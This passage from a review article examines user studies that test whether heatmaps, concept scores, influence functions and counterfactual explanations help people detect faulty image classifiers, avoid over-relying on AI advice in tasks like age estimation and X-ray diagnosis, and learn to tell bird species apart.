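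Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the "cause for concern" values that heatmaps of ordinary pictures don't reveal the fault. The value of 0.75 for guided backpropagation supports this. The values for the other methods are harder to interpret. By the researchers' own rule of thumb, a similarity between 0.2 and 0.4 is weak, so the heatmaps of the faulty and normal networks did differ, but noisy heatmaps get a low SSIM whatever makes them differ. Comparing two normal networks trained from different starting points would show how much of the difference is due to the fault. Even a difference caused by the fault would be of little use to a developer who has no normal network to compare.

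The methods did much worse on the blurred background. The exact values are uncertain because another table in the paper gives much higher figures for what appears to be the same comparison. For plain gradients, for example, it gives 0.70 instead of 0.21. The paper reports that results for the stripes were similar to those for the tag.

TCAV, which measures how a class score responds to a chosen concept, had fewer false alarms. When the researchers supplied the tag, the stripes and the blur as concepts, it detected the first two but not the blur. When they supplied only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores of faulty and normal networks did not differ significantly. TCAV thus depended on the developer guessing the fault, and extracting concepts automatically did little to change this. Automatic extraction isolated the tag as a separate segment in only 25% of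 the pictures tested, and it was ineffective for stripes and blur.

The team also tested *influence functions*, which rank training images by how strongly they affect the loss $\ell$ on a test image $x_t$. The influence of a training image $x_i$ is approximately

$$-\nabla_\theta\ell(x_t)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(x_i),$$

where $\theta$ are the network's weights and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If the test image has a tag and the most influential training images have one too, the network may be using it. But the developer has to choose a test image with a tag and notice what the training images have in common. A standard quality measure for such rankings, the share of influential images from the test image's own class, can even improve for a faulty network, since the tag links images of one class.

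### Would people recommend the faulty network?

The team then asked 200 people to assess dog classifiers, including 51 machine learning researchers and practitioners and 52 people with no knowledge of the subject. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, in the control condition, only the predictions. The researchers warned one group, but not the other, that the network might rely on a shortcut. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

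| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, people didn't clearly reject the faulty network, whichever explanation they saw. They did give it a lower median rating than in the control condition (3 instead of 4), and the paper marks this result as statistically significant for all three types of explanation. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the normal network still got a 4, so people distinguished between the two networks to some extent. With influential training images, both networks got a 3, which looks more like general scepticism.

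The warning alone did not help, since warned people who saw only predictions gave the faulty network a higher median rating than the normal one. Only those who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty network, with a median rating of 2. This makes sense because TCAV can give a number for a shortcut that someone has named, while people using a heatmap have to judge for themselves whether the highlighted area matters too much.

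A recommendation is an indirect measure of whether someone has found a fault. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that people considered a network fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Some people who gave the faulty dog classifier a 3 may also have noticed the shortcut and decided it was acceptable. Asking them to name the feature would have been a stricter test.

### Finding what matters in pictures of invented animals

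Sixt and colleagues asked that stricter question. So that nobody could rely on prior knowledge, they generated pictures of two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. One pair of legs is further in on Peeky than on Stretchy. In a narrow middle range, the position of the legs doesn't identify the animal, but Peekies are more often blue and Stretchies more often red. Outside that range, Peekies also have squarer blocks than Stretchies, but within it block shape adds no information. Background colour and posture are unrelated to the class.

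The researchers measured what the network had learned by changing one property at a time. Changing the legs altered 41.7% of predictions, compared with 7.1% for colour, 3.9% for block shape and 2.6% for the background. Shape and background are close on this measure, but changes in shape tended to push the output in a consistent direction, while changes in the background pushed it either way at random. The correct answers were therefore that legs, colour and shape were relevant, and that background and posture were not.

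Each participant saw one of three displays. The baseline was a grid of 50 pictures in five columns, ordered from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy. The concept display highlighted regions for five automatically extracted concepts. The counterfactual display showed animals changing gradually from one class towards the other.

The counterfactuals came from an *invertible* network, whose features $z=\varphi(x)$ can be turned back into a picture exactly. If the class score is $w\cdot z+b$, the counterfactual is

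$$\tilde x=\varphi^{-1}(z+\alpha w),$$

and the score changes by $\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$. No separate generator is involved, so there is less risk of irrelevant changes than with ordinary counterfactual methods. This makes the experiment a favourable test of counterfactuals.

Of the 240 people who completed the study, the team excluded 48 whose written answers showed serious misunderstandings or copied text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the other 192. Guessing would give 50%.

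| Display | All questions | Legs | Colour | Background | Shape | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 79.0 | 90.3 | 71.0 |
| Example pictures | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 95.8 | 93.0 | 70.4 |
| Concepts | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 | 32.2 |

Overall, the difference between counterfactuals and example pictures was not significant, though with groups of 62 and 71 people, the study could have missed a modest advantage. For single properties, counterfactuals helped people recognise that the legs and colour mattered, the kind of subtle bias a developer would want to find. But people who saw counterfactuals were also more likely to wrongly call the background relevant.

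Their written answers show why. The background did change slightly in the counterfactuals, and 12 of the 21 people who noticed this concluded that it mattered. A separate network measured an average change of 0.045 for the background and 0.662 for the legs, on scales from 0 to 1. These people had seen a real change but had no way to judge its importance. Showing the size of each change, or the effect of undoing it, might have prevented the mistake.

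Many people who saw example pictures missed the colour bias because they expected a strict rule. One participant reasoned that if colour mattered, all animals of one kind would have the same colour. Others understood that Peekies only had to be blue more often.

People who saw the concepts did worse than guessing, so the display must have misled them. For example, 81% called the background relevant. Many expected a relevant property to be highlighted completely and in every picture, but a highlighted animal could indicate its colour, shape or posture. The concepts also correlated only weakly with the network's output (0.21 to 0.34). The result is strong evidence against this display, but a method that tests a named concept, as TCAV does, could do better.

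### Ratings compared with performance

Two more recent studies asked people mainly for their opinions of explanations. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) showed gradient heatmaps to 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision. The heatmaps came from three versions of a network. One had standard training, one had *adversarial training*, which adds adversarial perturbations to the training pictures, and one had both adversarial training and a layer that smooths the feature maps. The students rated 60 heatmaps from 1 to 5 without knowing which network produced each one.

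| Network | Sufficient information | Trust in the classification | Accuracy on clothing pictures | Accuracy on small colour photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 2.08 | 2.02 | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| Adversarial training | 2.99 | 3.08 | 79.9% | 80.5% |
| Adversarial training and smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 80.3% | 80.8% |

The students trusted the network with smoothing most, although it made about twice as many errors on ordinary pictures as the network with standard training. It was much more robust to adversarial perturbations, but the students couldn't have seen that advantage in the heatmaps. Its heatmaps weren't much more faithful either. On a test that removes the highest-ranked pixels, they scored 0.23 and 0.24 on the two datasets, compared with 0.22 and 0.20 for standard training. The students praised its heatmaps for being clear and free of noise. But they never had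 to predict an output or find a fault, so their ratings can't show whether the clearer heatmaps would have helped them do either.

Trust was a poor guide to performance in the Oregon State team's studies, so a developer who chooses explanations by how much people like them may end up with more convincing explanations of a worse network.

In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), Panigrahi, Kim and colleagues interviewed 24 people about interactive explanations for a bird classifier. Participants could hide less important parts of an explanation, point at a region to see its label, or edit the bird's properties and see how the prediction and explanation changed. They generally preferred the labels to both the static explanations and the editable bird. Half found editing overwhelming, since six menus with two options each allow 64 different birds. But 20 found it useful for understanding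 the network's reasoning in general, and some used it to correct their misreadings of a static explanation.

Ratings of how well people understood the network did not differ significantly between the versions. The researchers mocked up the explanations to control what people saw, so the study couldn't measure whether anyone understood a real network better. Panigrahi and colleagues call for controlled experiments on performance. They also warn that people might keep editing a picture until the explanation matches what they already believe.

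People's idea of a good explanation can also differ from what a program produces. Delaney and colleagues asked people to correct misclassified drawings and handwritten digits so that the computer would recognise them. People made larger changes than counterfactual programs do, and their results looked more like typical members of the correct class. This finding may help researchers design counterfactuals that people can understand, but a counterfactual's resemblance to a human drawing is not evidence that it shows what the network uses.

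### Why the results differ

The studies' tasks varied greatly in difficulty. Shitole and colleagues asked students about covered versions of a photograph that they could see together with its explanation. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked about new pictures, so people had to work out a general rule. The dog study required even more reasoning, because people had to notice a feature, decide it was illegitimate and consider it serious enough to reject the network.

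The studies also differed in how much participants were told about what to suspect. Sixt and colleagues asked whether each of five properties was relevant, so participants didn't have to come up with the idea that colour might matter. Their results are therefore closer to those of the warned group in the dog study than to those of the group without a warning. Good results for counterfactuals on the five listed properties don't show that people would find a property that wasn't listed.

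A fault also has to be visible in the pictures people inspect. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing a heatmap on a picture that contains the suspected shortcut, for the class associated with that shortcut. A developer who doesn't suspect a particular shortcut can do this only by luck, which is less likely if the shortcut is rare. A blurred background may go unnoticed even when it is in every picture on the screen.

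The interface also matters, because people can misuse even a perfectly faithful explanation. Adebayo and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people could see the coefficients of a linear model of house prices, which describe such a model completely, but still struggled to find its mistakes. The highlighting in the SAG study reduced how much students had to search. Panigrahi and colleagues recommend that editable pictures allow only one change at a time. Their participants already worked this way in 61 of 72 trials, undoing each edit before trying another.

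Developers can also test whether an explanation helps them predict a network's outputs. After studying the explanation, a developer can write down what the network will output for 20 new edited pictures, then run it and count the correct predictions. Comparing this score with that of a colleague who has seen only example pictures and outputs would give a rough idea of whether the explanation helped.

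## Whether explanations improve people's own decisions

Developers study a classifier to predict its behavior or repair it, while a doctor who consults one about an X-ray wants to reach the right diagnosis. A birdwatcher may want to learn to tell two species apart without the classifier. Researchers test whether explanations improve a classifier's advice by measuring the decisions people make while they can see its prediction. If they want to know whether people have learned from the explanations, they take the classifier away and measure what people can do alone.

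### When accepting every prediction is better

People often decide better with a prediction and an explanation than with no help, but the prediction may account for the whole gain. An explanation helps only if people decide better with it than with the prediction alone. The cases where the classifier is wrong matter most, because when it is right, people could have decided correctly by following its prediction.

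*Over-reliance* means accepting advice even when it is wrong. Suppose a share $p$ of the advice is right. A person accepts a share $a$ of the right advice and replaces a share $r$ of the wrong advice with the correct answer. If rejecting right advice always leads to an error, the person's accuracy is

$$pa + (1-p)\,r.$$

If the advice is right 80% of the time and an explanation makes people accept all of it, their accuracy is 80%. Selective acceptance can be better or worse than that:

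| Reader | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Selects well | 95% | 50% | 86% |
| Selects badly | 85% | 40% | 76% |

With this advice, selecting is better than accepting everything only if $r > 4(1-a)$. Someone who rejects 5% of the right advice has to correct more than 20% of the wrong advice, and someone who rejects 15% has to correct more than 60%. An explanation that persuades everyone to accept all the advice would therefore worsen the decisions of people who select well. It would improve the decisions of people who select badly, but they would then contribute nothing, since the classifier could have made the same decisions alone.

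### Guessing ages with real and random heatmaps

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, ran a randomized trial in which 1,058 people guessed ages from photographs of faces. Some guessed without help, and others saw a network's prediction in various forms. Three groups saw the prediction with a heatmap. One group's heatmaps were made with integrated gradients from the same network, and another's were made the same way from a network trained on photographs whose background brightness depended on age. The third group saw random heatmaps that highlighted areas near the edge of the picture. All the predictions came from the same good network, so these three groups differed only in their heatmaps.

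| What people saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Prediction | 8.4 |
| Prediction and the network's own heatmap | 8.0 |
| Prediction and a heatmap from the network with the shortcut | 8.5 |
| Prediction and a random heatmap | 8.7 |
| Prediction from "Pat", a character who "isn't perfect" | 8.0 |
| Range of the three likeliest ages | 8.0 |

The network alone had an average error of 8.5 years on these photographs. Seeing its predictions clearly improved people's accuracy, but none of the heatmaps made a significant difference. People's average error was the same when the network was given a name and a face as when they saw its real heatmap. With about 83 people per group, the trial had a 93% chance of detecting a difference of one year, so it could have missed an improvement of a few months.

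Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's guesses came to the model's prediction. The heatmaps didn't significantly change trust either, even when the prediction was inaccurate. People rated how clear and reasonable the explanations seemed on a scale from 1 to 7, giving the real heatmaps 5.4 and the random ones 4.7. Some noticed that the random heatmaps highlighted the wrong places but kept using the predictions because the ages seemed about right.

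That was sensible here, because the network's predictions were good whatever the heatmap showed, and losing trust in them would probably have made participants' guesses worse. The trial is therefore a good test of whether heatmaps add anything to good advice, but it gives only weak evidence about whether people can use them to avoid bad advice.

### Heatmaps against similar pictures

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people without special training to decide whether a ResNet-34's prediction was correct. Everyone saw the picture, the predicted class and the network's confidence. Most people also saw one of four displays:

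- a Grad-CAM heatmap
- a heatmap from *extremal perturbation*, which searches for a region of fixed size that gives the class the highest confidence
- a heatmap of the most conspicuous object, made by a separate program that ignored the classifier
- the three training pictures of the predicted class that were most similar to the picture in the network's features.

The table shows the percentage of correct decisions on general ImageNet pictures and on pictures of 120 dog breeds.

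| Display | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Conspicuous object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar pictures | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, people did best when they saw similar pictures. For example, when the network called a bee-eater a lorikeet, the three lorikeets shown had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. On dogs, people did significantly worse with similar pictures or extremal perturbation than with the network's confidence alone. Two breeds can look almost identical to someone who doesn't know them, so three pictures of the wrong breed may seem to confirm the error.

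The researchers chose equal numbers of correctly classified pictures, misclassified pictures, and pictures with adversarial perturbations that fooled the network. Two thirds of the predictions were therefore wrong, so rejecting every prediction would have scored about 67%, more than any group achieved on the dogs. To estimate accuracy on ordinary pictures, the researchers left out the adversarial ones and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs. They compared people with a simple rule that accepts a prediction when the network's confidence exceeds a threshold.

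On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the rule was right 80.8% of the time and people who saw only the confidence 84.8%. People with any of the three heatmaps were about 6 to 8 points better than the rule. This is the best result for heatmaps in these trials, but one of the three contained no information about the classifier. The heatmaps may have helped people find the object in the picture without explaining anything about the classifier.

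The ranking changed on ordinary dog pictures. People shown similar pictures did best, at 82.9%, while the rule scored 81.1% and the groups shown heatmaps or only the confidence did worse than the rule. Nguyen and colleagues found that most explanations made people accept more predictions. This may explain much of the change, since accepting more predictions helps when most are right but hurts when two thirds are wrong.

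The team also checked whether people made better decisions with heatmaps that scored well on automatic measures such as the pointing game. The correlation between these scores and people's accuracy was at most 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and close to zero in the other cases. Choosing a heatmap method by its pointing score is therefore unlikely to help people who use its heatmaps to judge predictions.

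### Showing which patches match

A year later, two of the same researchers tested explanations that are part of how the classifier reaches its decision. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) starts from a *nearest-neighbour classifier*, which finds the 20 training pictures most similar to a new one and predicts their most common class. The background can mislead this classifier. It classified an ibex in front of a blue sky as a parachute because the similar pictures showed parachutes in the sky.

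Two new classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, take the 50 pictures most similar to the input and re-rank them by the similarity of five pairs of matching patches. They then use the top 20 to determine the class. The explanation shows up to five of these pictures with boxes around the matching patches, so people see comparisons that the classifier used.

The study's 709 participants, about 60 for each combination of display and dataset, again decided whether predictions were correct. Half of the predictions were wrong. On photographs of 200 bird species, people did best with the boxes. The last column of the table applies each group's acceptance and rejection rates to a classifier that is right 80% of the time.

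| Display | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected | Accuracy in the study | Accuracy if 80% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only (ResNet-50) | 89.9% | 41.2% | 65.5% | 80.1% |
| Similar pictures (nearest neighbours) | 96.3% | 33.2% | 64.8% | 83.7% |
| EMD-Corr with boxes | 84.9% | 50.3% | 67.6% | 78.0% |
| CHM-Corr with boxes | 86.0% | 53.5% | 69.7% | 79.5% |

People with CHM-Corr rejected many more of the classifier's errors than people who saw only its confidence, but they also rejected more of its correct predictions. With a classifier that is right 80% of the time, these extra rejections would cancel the benefit, and accepting every prediction would be slightly better. The nearest-neighbour display, which had the lowest accuracy of these four in the study, would then have the highest. At these rejection rates, CHM-Corr's display is better than the nearest-neighbour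 display only if fewer than about two thirds of the predictions are right.

This calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with a more accurate classifier, but they might well trust it more. It also counts every error equally. If accepting a wrong prediction is much more harmful than rejecting a right one, the display with boxes could still be better.

Each group also judged a different classifier with different errors, so the display was not the only thing that varied. Two further groups allow a cleaner comparison because they saw the same pictures from EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr without the boxes. On birds, the boxes raised accuracy from 64.1% to 67.6% for EMD-Corr and from 65.7% to 69.7% for CHM-Corr, both significant increases. This is good evidence that showing which parts match can help people with an unfamiliar subject. On ImageNet, where people knew most of the objects,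 the boxes made no significant difference. The most accurate group there, at 81.6%, saw only ResNet-50's prediction and confidence.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Doctors know more about X-rays than most people know about birds, so they might be better at noticing a bad explanation. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial published in *JAMA* in 2023. As The Hospitalist reports, hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers assigned 226 of them to see AI predictions with image-based explanations and 231 to see predictions without explanations. Each person saw six predictions, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis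 of hospitalized patients* (2024).

Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a deliberately biased one. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with the standard model and its explanations than without AI. With the biased model, accuracy was 11.3 points lower than without AI, and explanations did not prevent the drop. The 4.4-point gain doesn't measure the value of the explanations alone, because it compares having both a prediction and an explanation with having neither.

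The result for the biased model is more troubling than the result for random heatmaps in the age trial, because the biased model's explanations contained a real warning. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes them as highlighting irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A careful clinician could in principle have concluded that the model was using a sign of age instead of disease.

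The explanations may have failed to help partly because a doctor who sees a heatmap bright over the ribs still has to guess that the model is responding to the density of the bone rather than to something in the lung behind it. A written warning that the model tends to overdiagnose patients over 80 would be much easier to use, but someone would first have to find the bias.

### Choosing when to give advice

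Besides explanations, another way to help people avoid wrong advice is to let the classifier decide the cases where its confidence is high and leave the others to people. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen estimated from their data that this division raised accuracy on ImageNet by 2.5 points over the classifier alone, both for ResNet-50 without an explanation and for CHM-Corr with one. The gain therefore seems to come from dividing the work. On birds, where the people were novices, the average gain was only 0.02 points.

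*Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* found a similar benefit when expert doctors looked for acute respiratory distress syndrome on chest X-rays. The model was often more accurate when the doctors were unsure, and the doctors were more accurate when the model was unsure. Letting the model read each X-ray first and pass the uncertain ones to doctors gave better results than either alone. This works only if the model's confidence is low when it is wrong. A classifier that relies on a hospital tag may be confident in wrong answers, and it would never pass those X-rays to a doctor.

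Showing people reasons *against* the advice might also help. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), such counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23% and raised the accuracy of final decisions by 8 to 20% when they were shown only while people's trust was high. Showing them all the time helped less, and in one setting made decisions worse than showing none, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely.

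Wrong advice can persuade even people who already have the right answer. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered questions about meals for someone with diabetes, first alone and then with an AI system's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, people abandoned a correct answer in 94 of 203 cases. When it was right, they corrected 200 of 481 errors. Their overall accuracy rose from about 65% to 68%. The suggestions were right about 77% of the time, so people would have done better by accepting all of them, even though they were too trusting when the system was wrong.

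Chen and colleagues then added one of six aids, such as a confidence level or a visual explanation. The paper reports in one place that visual explanations significantly improved accuracy and in another that there was no significant gain, so it doesn't establish whether they helped.

Trials that give people advice together with counterfactual images are hard to find. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compares several kinds of counterfactual explanation in an online experiment, but its participants estimate house prices. A trial with images would need to include plenty of wrong predictions, because a program can usually produce a convincing counterfactual for those too. If a classifier mistakes a healthy lung for a diseased one, the counterfactual will show a slightly different lung that the classifier labels healthy. The doctor learns what would change the prediction, but still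 has to judge whether the original prediction was correct.

### Learning to tell birds apart

A classifier that recognises birds better than most people could also teach them where to look. The Oregon State team tried this with XNN, which summarises a network's evidence for a class in a few concepts and shows each as a heatmap. According to *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, these heatmaps raised people's accuracy at distinguishing five similar kinds of seagull from 56% to 72%. That is a gain of 16 percentage points; the 28% improvement stated in the review is relative to the starting accuracy.

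The team expected explanations to give a similar benefit for classifying four categories of breast cancer cells, a task that people without training in biology would presumably find difficult. But after a brief learning period, people classified the cells almost as well as the network did, and the explanations didn't help. Explanations can teach people only if the network has learned something that they can't easily learn from examples. The team found it hard to find such tasks, so the seagull result may not be typical.

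Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, taught people to distinguish pairs of bird species. In each session, a learner classified nine training pictures and then five test pictures from memory. After a mistake in training, one group learned only that the answer was wrong, and another also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap. A third group saw the bird beside one of the other species in a similar position, with boxes around the regions that, if swapped, would change the classifier's prediction.

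| Feedback after a mistake | Accuracy on the test |
|---|---|
| "Wrong" only | 71.1% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 74.3% |
| Counterfactual regions | 78.8% |

The order of the results is encouraging, but the study had only 26 participants, all graduate students of machine learning. Researchers normally require 95% confidence to call a difference significant, and the advantage of counterfactual regions reached only 87% over no explanation and 51% over Grad-CAM. Delaney and colleagues estimate that such a design needs more than 100 people and call the results indicative rather than conclusive. In a further test, nine people who knew nothing about machine learning were 61.7% accurate without explanations and 72.4% accurate with counterfactual regions, but this sample is too small to settle the question.

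*SCOUT* (2020) nevertheless cites the experiment as showing that this feedback is "much more effective" than telling learners whether they were right. The data don't support such a strong claim. The counterfactual feedback also gave learners a second picture to compare, chosen because the two birds were in similar positions. Comparing these learners with a group that saw the same pairs of pictures without the boxes would show how much the explanation itself contributed.

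*SCOUT* and *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) report later versions of this experiment, each with ten pairs of birds in the learning phase. In both, learners saw only the regions that the explanation selected. *Making Heads or Tails* concludes that people learn better when the two regions show corresponding parts, such as both birds' beaks. This design is good for comparing methods of selecting regions, but it can't show whether an explanation helps someone who sees the whole bird, because that person might notice the beak anyway.

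People can also learn a classifier's faults from its explanations. If the classifier recognises a seabird by the water behind it, a faithful explanation will direct learners to the water, and they will fail to recognise the bird on land. Goyal and colleagues found that 97% of the regions their method selected lay on the bird, so this was probably not a serious problem in their study. Anyone teaching with a classifier should make the same check before showing its explanations to learners, and include birds in unusual surroundings in the final test.
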